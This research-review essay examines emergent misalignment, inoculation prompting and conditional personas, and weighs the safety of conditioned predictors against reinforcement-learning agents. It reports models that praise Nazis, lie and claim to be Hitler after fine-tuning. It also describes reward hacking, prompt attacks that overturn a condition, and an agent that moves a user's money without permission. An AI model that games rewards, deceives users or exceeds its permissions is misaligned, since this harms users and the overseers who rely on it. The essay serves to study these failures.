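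The best-known evidence for the persona selection model is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They fine-tuned models on programming tasks in which the assistant always wrote insecure code, unasked and without warning the user. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that the resulting models also praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts when answering questions unrelated to code. Their accuracy on TruthfulQA fell to 47.4%.

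Betley and colleagues also trained two control models, one on secure answers to the same requests and the other on the same insecure answers to requests that explicitly asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither became broadly misaligned in the original tests. The second control is especially informative because only the requests differed from those used to train the misaligned model, as in the example with the three programmers.

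Fine-tuning can cause broad misalignment even when the answers are harmless. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on questions about art, music and literature, with answers that expressed unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. This produced some broad misalignment, while training on popular tastes did not. The persona selection model can explain the result if people with unpopular tastes are more often unpleasant in the pretraining text. But almost any result could be explained afterwards by some story about a character, so the explanation is more convincing when researchers use it to predict the result in advance.

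In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that broad misalignment also followed reward hacking in Anthropic's production reinforcement learning. The model earned reward by exploiting weaknesses in how its work was checked, instead of copying bad answers that researchers had written. This is closer to how developers train agents. The persona selection model predicts that a coding agent given full reward for special-casing the tests will become more like someone who cheats, in other tasks as well as in programming.

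Studies of networks' internal activity offer some support for the role of characters. Marks and colleagues cite work on GPT-4o that identified a feature, a pattern in the network's activity, which is more active in emergently misaligned versions. Strengthening the feature increased the misaligned behaviour, and weakening it reduced that behaviour. The feature is also active when the network reads quotations from morally questionable characters, so training seems to have used something the model had already learned. Other researchers found internal directions for traits such as "evil" and "sycophancy", and both prompts and training can shift the network's activity along them. However, Marks and colleagues warn that patterns carried over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make the evidence look more favourable than it is.

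### Does the whole character change?

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the villainous character a model picks up in training does not appear everywhere. This suggests that training doesn't simply replace the Assistant with a villain. They fine-tuned models from several developers on insecure code and on bad medical, financial and sports advice, in 12 combinations of model and dataset, and tested the resulting models on 822 prompts from real chatbot conversations. For each prompt, they measured how far the original model's internal representation was from the average representation of the training prompts.

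The closer a prompt was to the training data, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the models before fine-tuning. These figures appear to use averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, taken at the network layer where the relation was strongest, so the answer to a single prompt is harder to predict. The harmfulness scores came from a language model that agreed only moderately with human judges.

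Format also mattered. When Li and colleagues rewrote the medical advice as code, and the insecure code as advice, while trying to keep the content the same, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%. Someone who gives dangerous medical advice has the same character whether they write it as prose or as a Python function, so the character alone doesn't explain the difference.

Dubiński and colleagues found an even stronger dependence on context. They fine-tuned models on a mix of insecure code and harmless conversations, then asked them eight open questions, such as how to make money quickly. They also asked the same questions with an instruction to write the answer as a Python string, a harmless request that resembles the training data. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers.

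| Training data | Model | Ordinary questions | Answer as a Python string |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code | GPT-4o | below 0.4 | 22.3 |
| 20% insecure code | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1 | 31.2 |
| 90% insecure code | GPT-4o | below 0.4 | 25.0 |
| 90% insecure code | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1 | 43.3 |

The harmless data had taught the models to limit their misbehaviour to certain situations more than to stop it. Training on harmless data after the insecure code worked better. After 10,000 harmless examples, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the Python instruction and about a tenth as often without it.

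The cue can also be a topic. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked about being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the question mentioned a fishing trip instead.

The teaching control also had a weakness. GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code that users had requested behaved well on ordinary questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the question came with a note about preparing a class. For GPT-4o, the figure was only 0.3%.

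These results rule out a single new character that appears in every context, but Marks and colleagues don't claim that training produces one. A model can learn that the Assistant is harmful in files that look like code and kind elsewhere, much as a base model continues different documents as different writers. Dubiński and colleagues describe their results as conditional personas of this kind. Allowing for such personas makes the theory less predictive, because to predict the effect of training on an answer, we need to know both which character would give it and which features of the context the model will attach that character to.

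### Misalignment from the prompt alone

A prompt can also make a model broadly misaligned. The simplest ways are to tell it to be evil or to show it answers from an evil assistant. Li and colleagues compared both methods with fine-tuning on insecure code, using four models. They used 2,000 prompts from chatbot conversations, not selected to invite harmful answers. A negative correlation means answers became less harmful as prompts got further from the insecure code.

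| Method | Average correlation with distance | Average harmfulness (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on insecure code | −0.75 | 27.7 |
| An instruction to be evil | −0.08 | 49.9 |
| Eight examples of evil answers | +0.43 | 17.5 |

Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning does something fundamentally different from adopting an evil persona. But the average correlation for the instruction combines very different results, including −0.66 for Olmo-3.1, about the same as after fine-tuning, and +0.69 for Gemma-3. The comparison is also uneven, because the instruction to be evil applies to every question and the eight examples were openly evil answers on various topics, while a model fine-tuned on insecure code has to generalise from a narrow behaviour.

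A fairer test would put narrow examples, such as insecure code, in the prompt and then ask the model about something else. Li and colleagues cite Afonin and others, who report that narrow examples in a prompt can make a model broadly misaligned without any training, as the inferred-author account predicts.

### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

If training on an answer changes the Assistant because of what the answer implies about that character, then changing the request should change the effect of training. Inoculation prompting is based on this idea. Developers add an instruction to the training data that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then remove the instruction when they use the model. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully.

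In a first test with two harmless traits, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters, and the model learned both habits. When every training example also included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered new questions without that instruction in English, but still often in capitals. When the training examples instead included an instruction to capitalise, the model learned to answer in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

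They then added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, reward hacking and unpopular tastes. The models still learned the narrow behaviour in each case, but broad misalignment almost disappeared. MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that inoculation greatly reduced misalignment in their reinforcement learning runs.

Tan and colleagues attribute the effect to weaker training pressure. An instruction that asks for a behaviour makes it more probable before training begins, so training has less to change. Training raises a single token's score in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. If the instruction raises $p$ from 10% to 95%, $1 - p$ falls from 0.9 to 0.05. This fits the persona selection model, because an answer that any character would give after such an instruction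 is also weak evidence about the character giving it.

The instruction's effect depends on what the model has learned to associate with it. In a two-stage experiment, Tan and colleagues first taught a small Qwen model to write in Spanish when told "You are Bob" and in capitals when told "You are Alice". They then trained it on Spanish answers in capitals. Adding "You are Bob" to this second dataset limited the spread of Spanish about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals, and Tan and colleagues don't explain why.

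### How much is dependence on the training prompt?

Inoculation might instead work because a model trained with the same sentence in front of every example learns to show the new behaviour only when that sentence is present. Removing the sentence would then reduce the behaviour. If this is the reason, an unrelated sentence should work too, and the method should also suppress traits developers want to keep.

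The evidence for this objection is mixed. For insecure code, Tan and colleagues tried a meaningless string and a placebo that closely resembled a working instruction but didn't mention errors in the code. Neither prevented misalignment, so a fixed sentence alone wasn't enough. However, they didn't repeat this test on the dataset about tastes, where it would have been especially useful because the answers have no obvious link to malice. In the first experiment, inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish also made it somewhat worse at learning to write in capitals, though this didn't happen with the Qwen model.

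Critics who repeated such experiments on small models found more dependence on the prompt. In several set-ups, unrelated sentences also suppressed some traits, and a fixed inoculation prompt often weakened the wanted trait as well as the unwanted one. When the critics reworded the prompt thousands of times, so that no single sentence appeared throughout training, much of the wanted trait returned, but usually so did some of the unwanted one. They don't claim that dependence on the prompt explains everything, and how much it explains seems to vary greatly between set-ups.

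An inoculated model can still show the behaviour it was inoculated against. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 questions that asked for an unusual answer format, with answers that matched Hitler's biography. When given that format and asked its name, the model said it was Hitler 31% of the time. They then trained ten models with the added instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without this instruction, seven of the ten said they were Hitler at most 1% of the time. When tested with it, the nine models for which inoculation had worked said so close to 100% of the time.

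In some of these models, similar instructions also brought the persona back, including "When roleplaying, be funny!" and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters". The second instruction means the opposite of the training prompt, so it shouldn't bring the persona back if the model responds only to meaning. But it shares several words with that prompt, which supports the critics' view that part of the effect is a learned response to particular text. A different inoculation prompt worked much better, and only instructions very close to it brought the persona back.

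Most of these experiments fine-tuned models on answers they hadn't written, whereas reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers. To get closer to that case, Dubiński and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, then trained it on those answers with the instruction included. When tested with the same instruction, it gave misaligned answers to the open questions 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. Instructions with a similar form or the opposite meaning no longer caused misalignment. Qwen3-32B, however, did not improve in a similar test.

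### Facts and rules in the context and in the weights

A model can generalize a character trait far beyond its training examples and still fail to generalize a simple fact. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), researchers fine-tuned models on invented facts of the form "<name> is <description>". The models could then give the description when prompted with the name, but not the name when prompted with the description.

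This is a problem for the idea that fine-tuning on a statement conditions a model on its being true. Suppose an invented celebrity fits a description with probability 0.9, the prior chance that a text is about her is 1 in 100,000, and the chance that it is about someone else who fits the description is 1 in a billion. Bayes' rule then gives her name a probability above 99.9% given the description. Left-to-right training on sentences that start with her name raises the probability of the description after the name, but the loss doesn't require the probability of the name after the description to change.

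Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared fine-tuning a model on facts with giving it the same facts in its context. They used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and roughly 3,600 training examples about fictional celebrities. With the whole dataset in its context, the model identified almost all the celebrities from their descriptions. After fine-tuning, its accuracy was near zero because it always chose names that had appeared as answers during training.

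The gap was smaller on other tasks. Lampinen and colleagues built a network of facts about 110 categories of animals and objects and replaced the key words with invented ones, so the model couldn't rely on its earlier training. A training document might state that all "gruds" are "abmes" and that "abmes" are "rony", and the model would be tested on whether "gruds" are "rony". Putting the documents in the context worked better than fine-tuning for such deductions and for reversals. But fine-tuning did better than chance on reversals here, perhaps because the model could also infer the answer from related facts. When the only fact in the training data about a category was its parent category, both methods did poorly.

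Developers can train some of this advantage into the weights. Lampinen and colleagues gave a model the training data in its context, had it write rephrasings, reversals and further inferences, and fine-tuned on the original data plus these additions. Accuracy on the celebrity reversals rose to about the level of in-context learning, and accuracy on several other tests exceeded it. The benefit of rephrasing may also help explain the Pangolin result, since that model was trained on many paraphrases of one statement.

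In-context learning doesn't always generalise better than fine-tuning. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) gave 18 open models up to 1,024 strings from artificial languages with exact grammars, either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data. They tested whether each model gave higher probability to new grammatical strings than to ungrammatical ones, some of which differed by only a few tokens. Fine-tuning usually did better on new strings from the same language. On other languages the two methods did equally well, and both succeeded only when the new language was close to the original.

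The two studies test different things. A grammar is a pattern repeated across many examples, so a model can learn it gradually through fine-tuning, while a reversal uses a single fact in a way the training data never showed. Ghosh and colleagues also used models of at most 13 billion parameters, whose ability to learn from context varied widely and depended on which tokens made up the language. But the distinction between skills and facts doesn't fully explain the difference. In a preliminary test, Lampinen and colleagues taught a model an invented procedure similar to differentiation, and examples in the context worked better than fine-tuning, especially when there were few of them.

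The same instruction can therefore affect an agent differently depending on whether it appears in the prompt or in training data. If a company's rules are that refunds need a manager's approval and that closing an account triggers a refund, an agent with both rules in its context can probably work out that closing an account needs approval. An agent fine-tuned on the two rules separately may repeat each one correctly but miss the connection unless the training data states it.

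### What the persona selection model may leave out

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and they describe a range of views. At one extreme, close to the RLHF conditioning hypothesis, all goals belong to the characters that the network simulates. At the other, the network has its own goals and plays the Assistant only as long as this serves those goals.

Some of the evidence from Marks and colleagues counts against the strictest version of the first view. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user tosses a coin to choose between asking a probability question and requesting a program to poison a city's water supply. The text stopped just before the result, so the model had to continue the user's words, not the Assistant's. It wrote the result that led to the harmless task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Across similar texts, the base model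 gave each side a probability of about 50%. A pure predictor should not favour the result the Assistant would prefer. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may have spread to everything the model writes, but a network with preferences of its own could produce the same result.

A system can also behave in a way that no single character intends. In one example, a model can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to answer questions well but deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to simulate a dishonest Alice, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system as a whole deceives the user, although neither character lies. Studying Alice's traits wouldn't reveal this, because the deception comes from the rule for switching between characters.

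The larger worry is that long reinforcement learning runs may distort a character instead of selecting one. Reinforcement learning can produce skilled, goal-directed play in chess and Go from a random network, which has no characters to select from. The more a training run changes a language model, the less reason we have to expect it to resemble anyone in the pretraining text. Reward also depends on results, so if no human character would act in the highest-scoring way, training has to build that behaviour from something else. This seems most likely in tasks unlike anything people write about, such as running hundreds of factories from raw sensor readings.

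Marks and colleagues accept that heavier training could weaken their account, but argue that it might not. A network that can already simulate people pursuing goals can reuse that ability to pursue new ones, and training probably adapts existing machinery more easily than it builds a replacement. They add that developers scaled up this stage of training substantially during 2025 without seeming to make the persona selection model a worse guide to behaviour, though this is an impression from researchers at one company. The experiments by Tan, Li and Dubiński and their colleagues don't show whether heavier training weakens the account either, because they all used supervised fine-tuning, mostly on a few thousand examples. A more direct test would train one base model with reinforcement learning for progressively longer, and check at each stage whether the characters suggested by its training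 answers still predict what it does elsewhere.

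## Is an agent made by conditioning safer than one made by reinforcement learning?

Conditioning is probably safer than reinforcement learning when the model writes something a person could have written and someone reads it before it is acted on. The advantage shrinks once a scaffold runs the model in a loop, because the model then reads its own output, receives text from strangers and changes the situation it is predicting. The evidence is mostly arguments and small experiments, and it includes no comparison of equally capable agents made by the two methods.

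### The case for predictors

Hubinger and colleagues define conditioning by its result. Prompting counts, and so does fine-tuning, provided the finished network is still a predictor. RLHF therefore counts only if the RLHF conditioning hypothesis is true. Their case rests on five premises:

1. A large pretrained model works like a model of the world. It infers what situation probably produced the text so far, then predicts what the process that collected its training data would record next.
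2. Prediction is a simple objective, so pretraining is fairly unlikely to produce a network that predicts well only to serve some other goal.
3. A predictor has no goals of its own about the world. Any goals in its output belong to whoever it is predicting.
4. Developers can find conditions under which the most likely author is a capable and well-meaning person.
5. Work at that level is useful enough to matter. The ceiling is roughly what a group of highly capable people could do under perfect conditions in, say, five years.

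They conclude that careful conditioning is the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work out of a language model.

The argument about simplicity depends on how much a network has to store beyond its model of the world. A predictor needs little more than the rule "output what comes next". A network that satisfies human preferences has to store those preferences, or at least where to find them in its model of the world. A deceptive network can store some simple goal and work out during training which behaviour will keep it from being changed. It is therefore simpler than a network that really satisfies human preferences, but at most slightly simpler than a predictor.

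Pretraining also scores each prediction separately, so it does not directly reward planning ahead, and information about its own situation helps a network only slightly in predicting web pages. Hubinger and colleagues expect both protections to weaken under reinforcement learning. They concede that a network needs machinery for long-term planning to predict people, and that later training could repurpose it. A predictor also needs some model of how its data were collected, which adds complexity, so they would like interpretability tools to confirm what training has produced.

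An example from *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* helps explain the claim that a predictor has no goals of its own. Asked for a lot of paperclips, a predictor describes someone buying a lot of paperclips from a shop, because conditioning ranks outcomes by how likely they are. An optimiser ranks them by the number of paperclips, so it has a reason to look for extreme plans. The essay treats it as less certain that training will produce a predictor. It describes the arguments that pretraining won't produce an optimiser as weak, and warns that reinforcement learning on a powerful language model might produce one directly.

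### Predicting a misaligned AI

Hubinger and colleagues worry most that a model asked for very capable work may predict that a misaligned AI wrote it. They gave text-davinci-002, a fine-tuned version of GPT-3.5, the heading "The future of AI". It wrote a bland article and attributed it to an AI writer at the end. When they asked for the author straight after the heading, it gave the name Sophia instead, so the text of the article may have led the model to predict an AI author.

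Such evidence gets stronger as AI improves. In 1990, an exceptionally strong chess game almost certainly had human players, while by 2022 it almost certainly had a computer playing. Suppose a model gives probability $q$ to a powerful misaligned AI that already exists and can make any condition $c$ come true, and people would meet $c$ without it with probability $h$. Then

$$P(\text{AI} \mid c) = \frac{q}{q + (1 - q)\,h}$$

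If $q$ is 1% and people would meet the condition half the time, the AI is the author 2% of the time. That rises to 50% if people would meet it once in a hundred times, and to 91% if once in a thousand. People are very unlikely to produce a complete solution to AI alignment within a year, so asking for one is dangerous.

This can happen even if no such AI exists, because the model only has to assign some probability to its existence. The model doesn't have to be superintelligent either, since even a human researcher trying hard to write as a hostile superintelligence would be unsafe to trust. Predicting the future increases the risk because $q$ is higher there. If misaligned AIs are likely in the future, predictions of future research are unsafe, so the method works best when such AIs are unlikely and it is least needed.

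Hubinger and colleagues go through eight remedies and find a limit to each:

| Remedy | Why it might help | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only proofs that a machine can check | The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof | Few useful outputs take this form, and people who read them are still exposed |
| Describe a world with little AI, such as one where a disaster has destroyed chip factories | People become more likely authors | An AI that already exists could have faked the evidence, so $q$ sets a floor |
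| Train only on older text | $q$ was lower in the past | This discards recent data, and a model that has seen later text knows that an invented past is false |
| Describe a world where developers build AI by a safer method | An AI author would more likely be well-meaning | Someone has to know what the safer method is |
| Ask the model which conditions to use | People are more likely to solve this than the whole alignment problem | The answer may itself be a prediction of an AI |
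| Split the work into short, separate runs | Each run asks for something less surprising | The runs can't build on each other |
| Remove AI-written text from the training data | The model may learn that AI text never gets into its data | A few missed texts spoil the lesson, and an AI could persuade people to write for it |
| Ask for less | Requests within human ability keep $h$ high | This gives up anything beyond what people could do |

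They combine the last remedy with a rule that developers should try less and less likely conditions and stop when the model's work no longer improves. Asking for more than the model can do adds risk without any benefit.

The limit on splitting up the work is a problem for agents. Feeding the output of one run into the next lowers $h$ each time, because a year's research that appears overnight is more surprising than the same research after a year. The same happens as an agent's context fills up with its own earlier work. Separate runs avoid this build-up, but if each has an independent 1% chance of predicting a misaligned AI, the chance that at least one of 100 does so is 63%.

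For everyday tasks such as repairing a small program, $h$ is high and the worry hardly applies. But developers usually tell an assistant that it is an AI system, so the model predicts an AI from the start, and it matters a great deal which kind of AI it predicts.

### Later text can undo a prompt

A developer who relies on a condition has to keep it in force for the whole run, and other text may defeat it. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, 2023) proves that if a model has any probability above zero of showing a behaviour, some prompts can bring it out, and longer prompts can do so with higher probability. The proof uses a theoretical framework called Behavior Expectation Bounds, so the result applies to real models only as far as that framework describes them.

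On the inferred-author account, a longer attack would be more likely to succeed, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose the developer's prompt leaves odds of one to a million that the writer is malicious. An attacker then adds lines, each of which a malicious writer is ten times as likely to write as a helpful one. Six lines make the odds even, and eight make them 100 to 1 in favour of the malicious writer. If better alignment makes the malicious writer a thousand times less likely at the start, the attacker needs only three more lines to reach the same odds. The calculation assumes that every line adds fresh evidence, which may not be true of real attacks.

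This is a serious problem for prompting, but it doesn't favour reinforcement learning. The theorem covers any alignment process that makes a behaviour rarer without removing it, and Wolf suggests that RLHF may make models easier to prompt into bad behaviour. In practice, the risk depends on how much text an attacker needs, and training may help there. The Pythia model that Castillo and colleagues fine-tuned to follow steering instructions kept far more of its steering under attack than a conventional prompted model, although the two models also differed in other ways.

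The theorem also covers which prompts exist, but not how often an agent will encounter them. Ordinary web pages and e-mails may rarely contain such prompts, but an attacker can put one on a page for the agent to find. A scaffold can repeat the developer's instructions at every step, which adds evidence for the helpful writer, and it can block dangerous actions regardless of what the model has read. Both defences work for prompted and trained agents.

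### A scaffold can optimise a flawed measure

A system can also begin to maximise a score without any training. In *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents*, Pan (2026) describes in-context reward hacking, where an agent does better on the stated measure of its goal over repeated rounds of feedback but also causes more harm, while its weights stay the same.

In one experiment, GPT-4 wrote tweets intended to get a lot of engagement. Each round, the scaffold put earlier tweets and their results into the context, and the model wrote new versions. Engagement and toxicity both rose with the number of rounds. In another example, a banking agent gets an error when it tries to pay a bill because the balance is too low, so it moves money from the user's other accounts without permission. In tests with simulated tools, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often recovered from such errors, but the more errors they tried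 to get around, the more unsafe actions they took.

The model may be predicting well at every step of this loop, since someone who has just seen angry tweets do well might write an angrier one. The selection comes from the loop, which puts high-scoring tweets in the model's prompt and has it write more. A safety case based only on the network would miss this selection.

GPT-4's tweets became more toxic even when its prompt told it to avoid toxicity, and using larger Claude 3 models made the problem worse. Engagement and toxicity also rose when four agents competed for engagement. Pan recommends testing agents over more rounds, in more kinds of feedback loop, and with unusual events added. For instance, raising the rate of simulated errors exposed more rule-breaking by GPT-3.5. These models date from early 2024 or before, and newer ones may follow explicit limits better, but Pan notes that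 feedback loops have since caused misalignment in deployed systems, including Grok and Codex.

But trained agents run in the same loops, and they also bring any reward hacking they learned in training. A loop of a few dozen rounds applies much less optimisation pressure than thousands of weight updates. It also leaves a written record, and its effect disappears when someone clears the context. So the objection is right that prompted agents undergo some optimisation, but they may undergo less of it than trained agents.

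A related problem arises when a prediction changes what it predicts. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, a model predicts that a share price will fall, which leads people to sell and the price to fall. A model that took this influence into account could favour predictions that make the world easier to predict, whether or not anyone wants that world. Pretraining doesn't teach a model to do this or to avoid it, because the model's predictions never affect its training text. An agent's output, however, affects what it sees next at almost every step. Asking the model about a world in which nobody reads its prediction would help, but other predictive systems could still react to it.

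Pan also gives a rough comparison that favours prompting. His Machiavelli benchmark labels more than half a million scenes in 134 text adventure games for deception, harm and the pursuit of power. Agents trained by reinforcement learning to score points behaved less ethically than agents that chose at random, while a prompt could steer language model agents away from harm. In one game, an agent recognised that killing a character would earn points but chose not to because its prompt told it to behave ethically. However, the two kinds of agent had different designs, and the trained agents were rewarded only for points. They also behaved better when Pan gave them an artificial conscience, so the comparison mainly shows the effect of training with a reward that excludes ethics.

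### How the training text portrays AI

When a prompt sets up an AI assistant, the base model predicts what the assistant would do based on what its training text says about AI assistants. Suppose 10% of the AI characters in that text deceive their users when they have something to gain. A good predictor with no other information would then write a deceptive assistant about 10% of the time. If developers added twice as many AI characters as the text already had, all of them honest, the share would fall to about 3%.

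The Pangolin experiment suggests that a model can learn an AI's habits from statements about that AI, at least when the habits are simple. Researchers publish many statements that AIs scheme against their developers, and these might similarly teach a model to scheme.

Work from 2025 and 2026 on alignment pretraining treats this as something developers can control by choosing or writing pretraining text that shows AIs behaving well. One proposal would use tags like those of Korbak and colleagues to mark synthetic training text as either human writing, which includes selfish behaviour, or writing by an AI with no selfish aims. The model could then learn how people deceive each other without treating deception as something the AI does, and a scaffold could block any switch to the human tag.

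Adding good examples of AI behavior to the training data runs against the advice of Hubinger and colleagues to remove AI text and have the model predict people. Removing AI text requires an almost perfect filter, which becomes harder to build as more of the internet comes from AI. Adding good examples is easier, but the bad ones remain in the data, and an unusually demanding request or a hostile prompt may still lead the model to imitate them.

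The objection also applies to reinforcement learning, which starts from the same base model. When several characters would earn the same reward, the pretraining text helps determine which one the model ends up resembling. But the pretraining text probably matters more for a prompted agent, because no later training corrects what the base model learned.

### Are conditioned agents too weak to compete?

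A safe method does little good if developers abandon it for a more capable one. Hubinger and colleagues accept that a model that predicts people can't match agents of unlimited ability, but argue that it can compete with agents up to the level of the best human groups. If a task needs long-term planning, the model can predict people who plan.

They see a serious problem in how a model that predicts a person would divide up its work. It would split a problem into parts that suit people, though different parts might suit the model's own strengths better. Telling the predicted person to plan around an AI's strengths would reintroduce AI into the scenario being predicted. A predictor also uses some of its capacity on details such as spelling and choice of synonyms, though they think a prompt that specifies the style would reduce this.

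A model that predicts a human assistant will also claim to be human, which is undesirable in a product. Developers could have the model predict a person pretending to be an AI, or have a second model rewrite the answers. Both fixes make the condition stranger, which makes the model more likely to predict text written by an AI.

In 2023, pretraining took up nearly all the compute, and fine-tuning seemed mostly to target existing abilities. Reinforcement learning has since taken a growing share of the compute. When Rank and colleagues prompted base models with worked examples, the models did far worse than their developers' fine-tuned versions, especially on function calling. Brief training fixed most of the function-calling problem, and perhaps a model with only that much training is still a predictor. But an agent made purely by prompting a base model would struggle to compete in 2026.

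Competition also affects how people use the models. Training a large model differently from everyone else is expensive, but trying a different prompt costs almost nothing. Even if one team conditions its model carefully, another team with an equally good model, or a careless member of the first team, can still use any prompt. Hubinger and colleagues consider this one of the largest difficulties with their approach.

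Self-delusion and predictor-policy incoherence limit what a simulated agent can do. Developers normally remove these limits by training the model on its own runs, but Douglas and colleagues suggest keeping them as a form of oversight. Developers would design training data so that the model simulates capable agents with mistaken beliefs about what they can control or which complicated plans they could carry out.

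The card game shows how this might work. Suppose a harmful plan needs ten correct choices in a row between two options, and the agents in the training data choose at random. Agents that start this plan complete it once in 1,024 attempts, while a harmless alternative succeeds half the time. If agents start each plan equally often, a model conditioned on success will choose the harmful one at odds of 1 to 512. However, the model will complete the harmful plan whenever it starts it, while the harmless plan will still succeed only half the time. Each round of exact retraining on the model's own successes therefore doubles the odds of the harmful plan, and after nine rounds the model is equally likely to choose either.

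So the protection could disappear under ordinary reinforcement learning, and anyone with access to the weights could remove it on purpose. A model that avoids long harmful plans will also avoid long useful ones, unless the training data separate the two. Self-delusion seems the riskier limit to keep, because an agent that wrongly expects its actions to succeed may be more reckless, like the simulated trader who always expected a profit. Douglas and colleagues suggest the idea briefly and don't test it.

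### Reading a prompt and reading a reward

One clear advantage of a prompt over a reward is that a developer can read the prompt, compare it with last week's version and delete a sentence that causes trouble. The effect of a reward is spread across the model's weights, and many different learned behaviors may be consistent with the same reward.

Some rewards are easier to interpret than others. Hubinger and colleagues note that rewarding camera images that contain a cat is equivalent to conditioning on a cat being in the image, while rewarding beautiful images could also teach a model to predict someone who wants the judge's approval. Few of the qualities developers want in an agent are as simple as whether an image contains a cat.

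Reading a prompt doesn't reveal what the model infers from it, though. Hubinger and colleagues gave a version of GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it replied that there is no single solution. When they added that the document was a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, the model wrote that the report presented a full solution. It is unclear whether the added words produced the model's best attempt or only a more confident tone. In a long agent run, the developer's prompt may also be a small part of the context, with the rest coming from tools, web pages and the model itself.

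Interpretability tools may also narrow the gap. Pan trained a copy of a model to answer plain-language questions about another copy's internal activity. It could often identify a hidden persona, even when the visible answers fitted several, such as Alan Turing and Claude Shannon. The persona in those tests came from an instruction, which is probably easier to detect than a goal that developed over months of reinforcement learning. Still, if such tools improve, developers may be able to inspect a reward's effect after training, even if they can't predict it beforehand.

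### Why incidents with current agents don't settle the question

Developers build current agents with both training and scaffolding, so an incident may not show which of the two caused it. Suppose an agent asked to fix a bug also changes files outside its authorised scope. Reinforcement learning might have rewarded results regardless of the method. But an error message might also have prompted the agent to look for a way around it, as with the bank transfer. The permissions might have been too loose, or the instructions unclear about what was in scope.

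To separate these causes, researchers would have to make two agents from the same base model, one mainly by conditioning and one by reinforcement learning, and give them the same tools, permissions and tasks. The agents would also have to be about equally capable. Otherwise the conditioned agent might look safer only because it is worse at carrying out any plan, harmful or useful.
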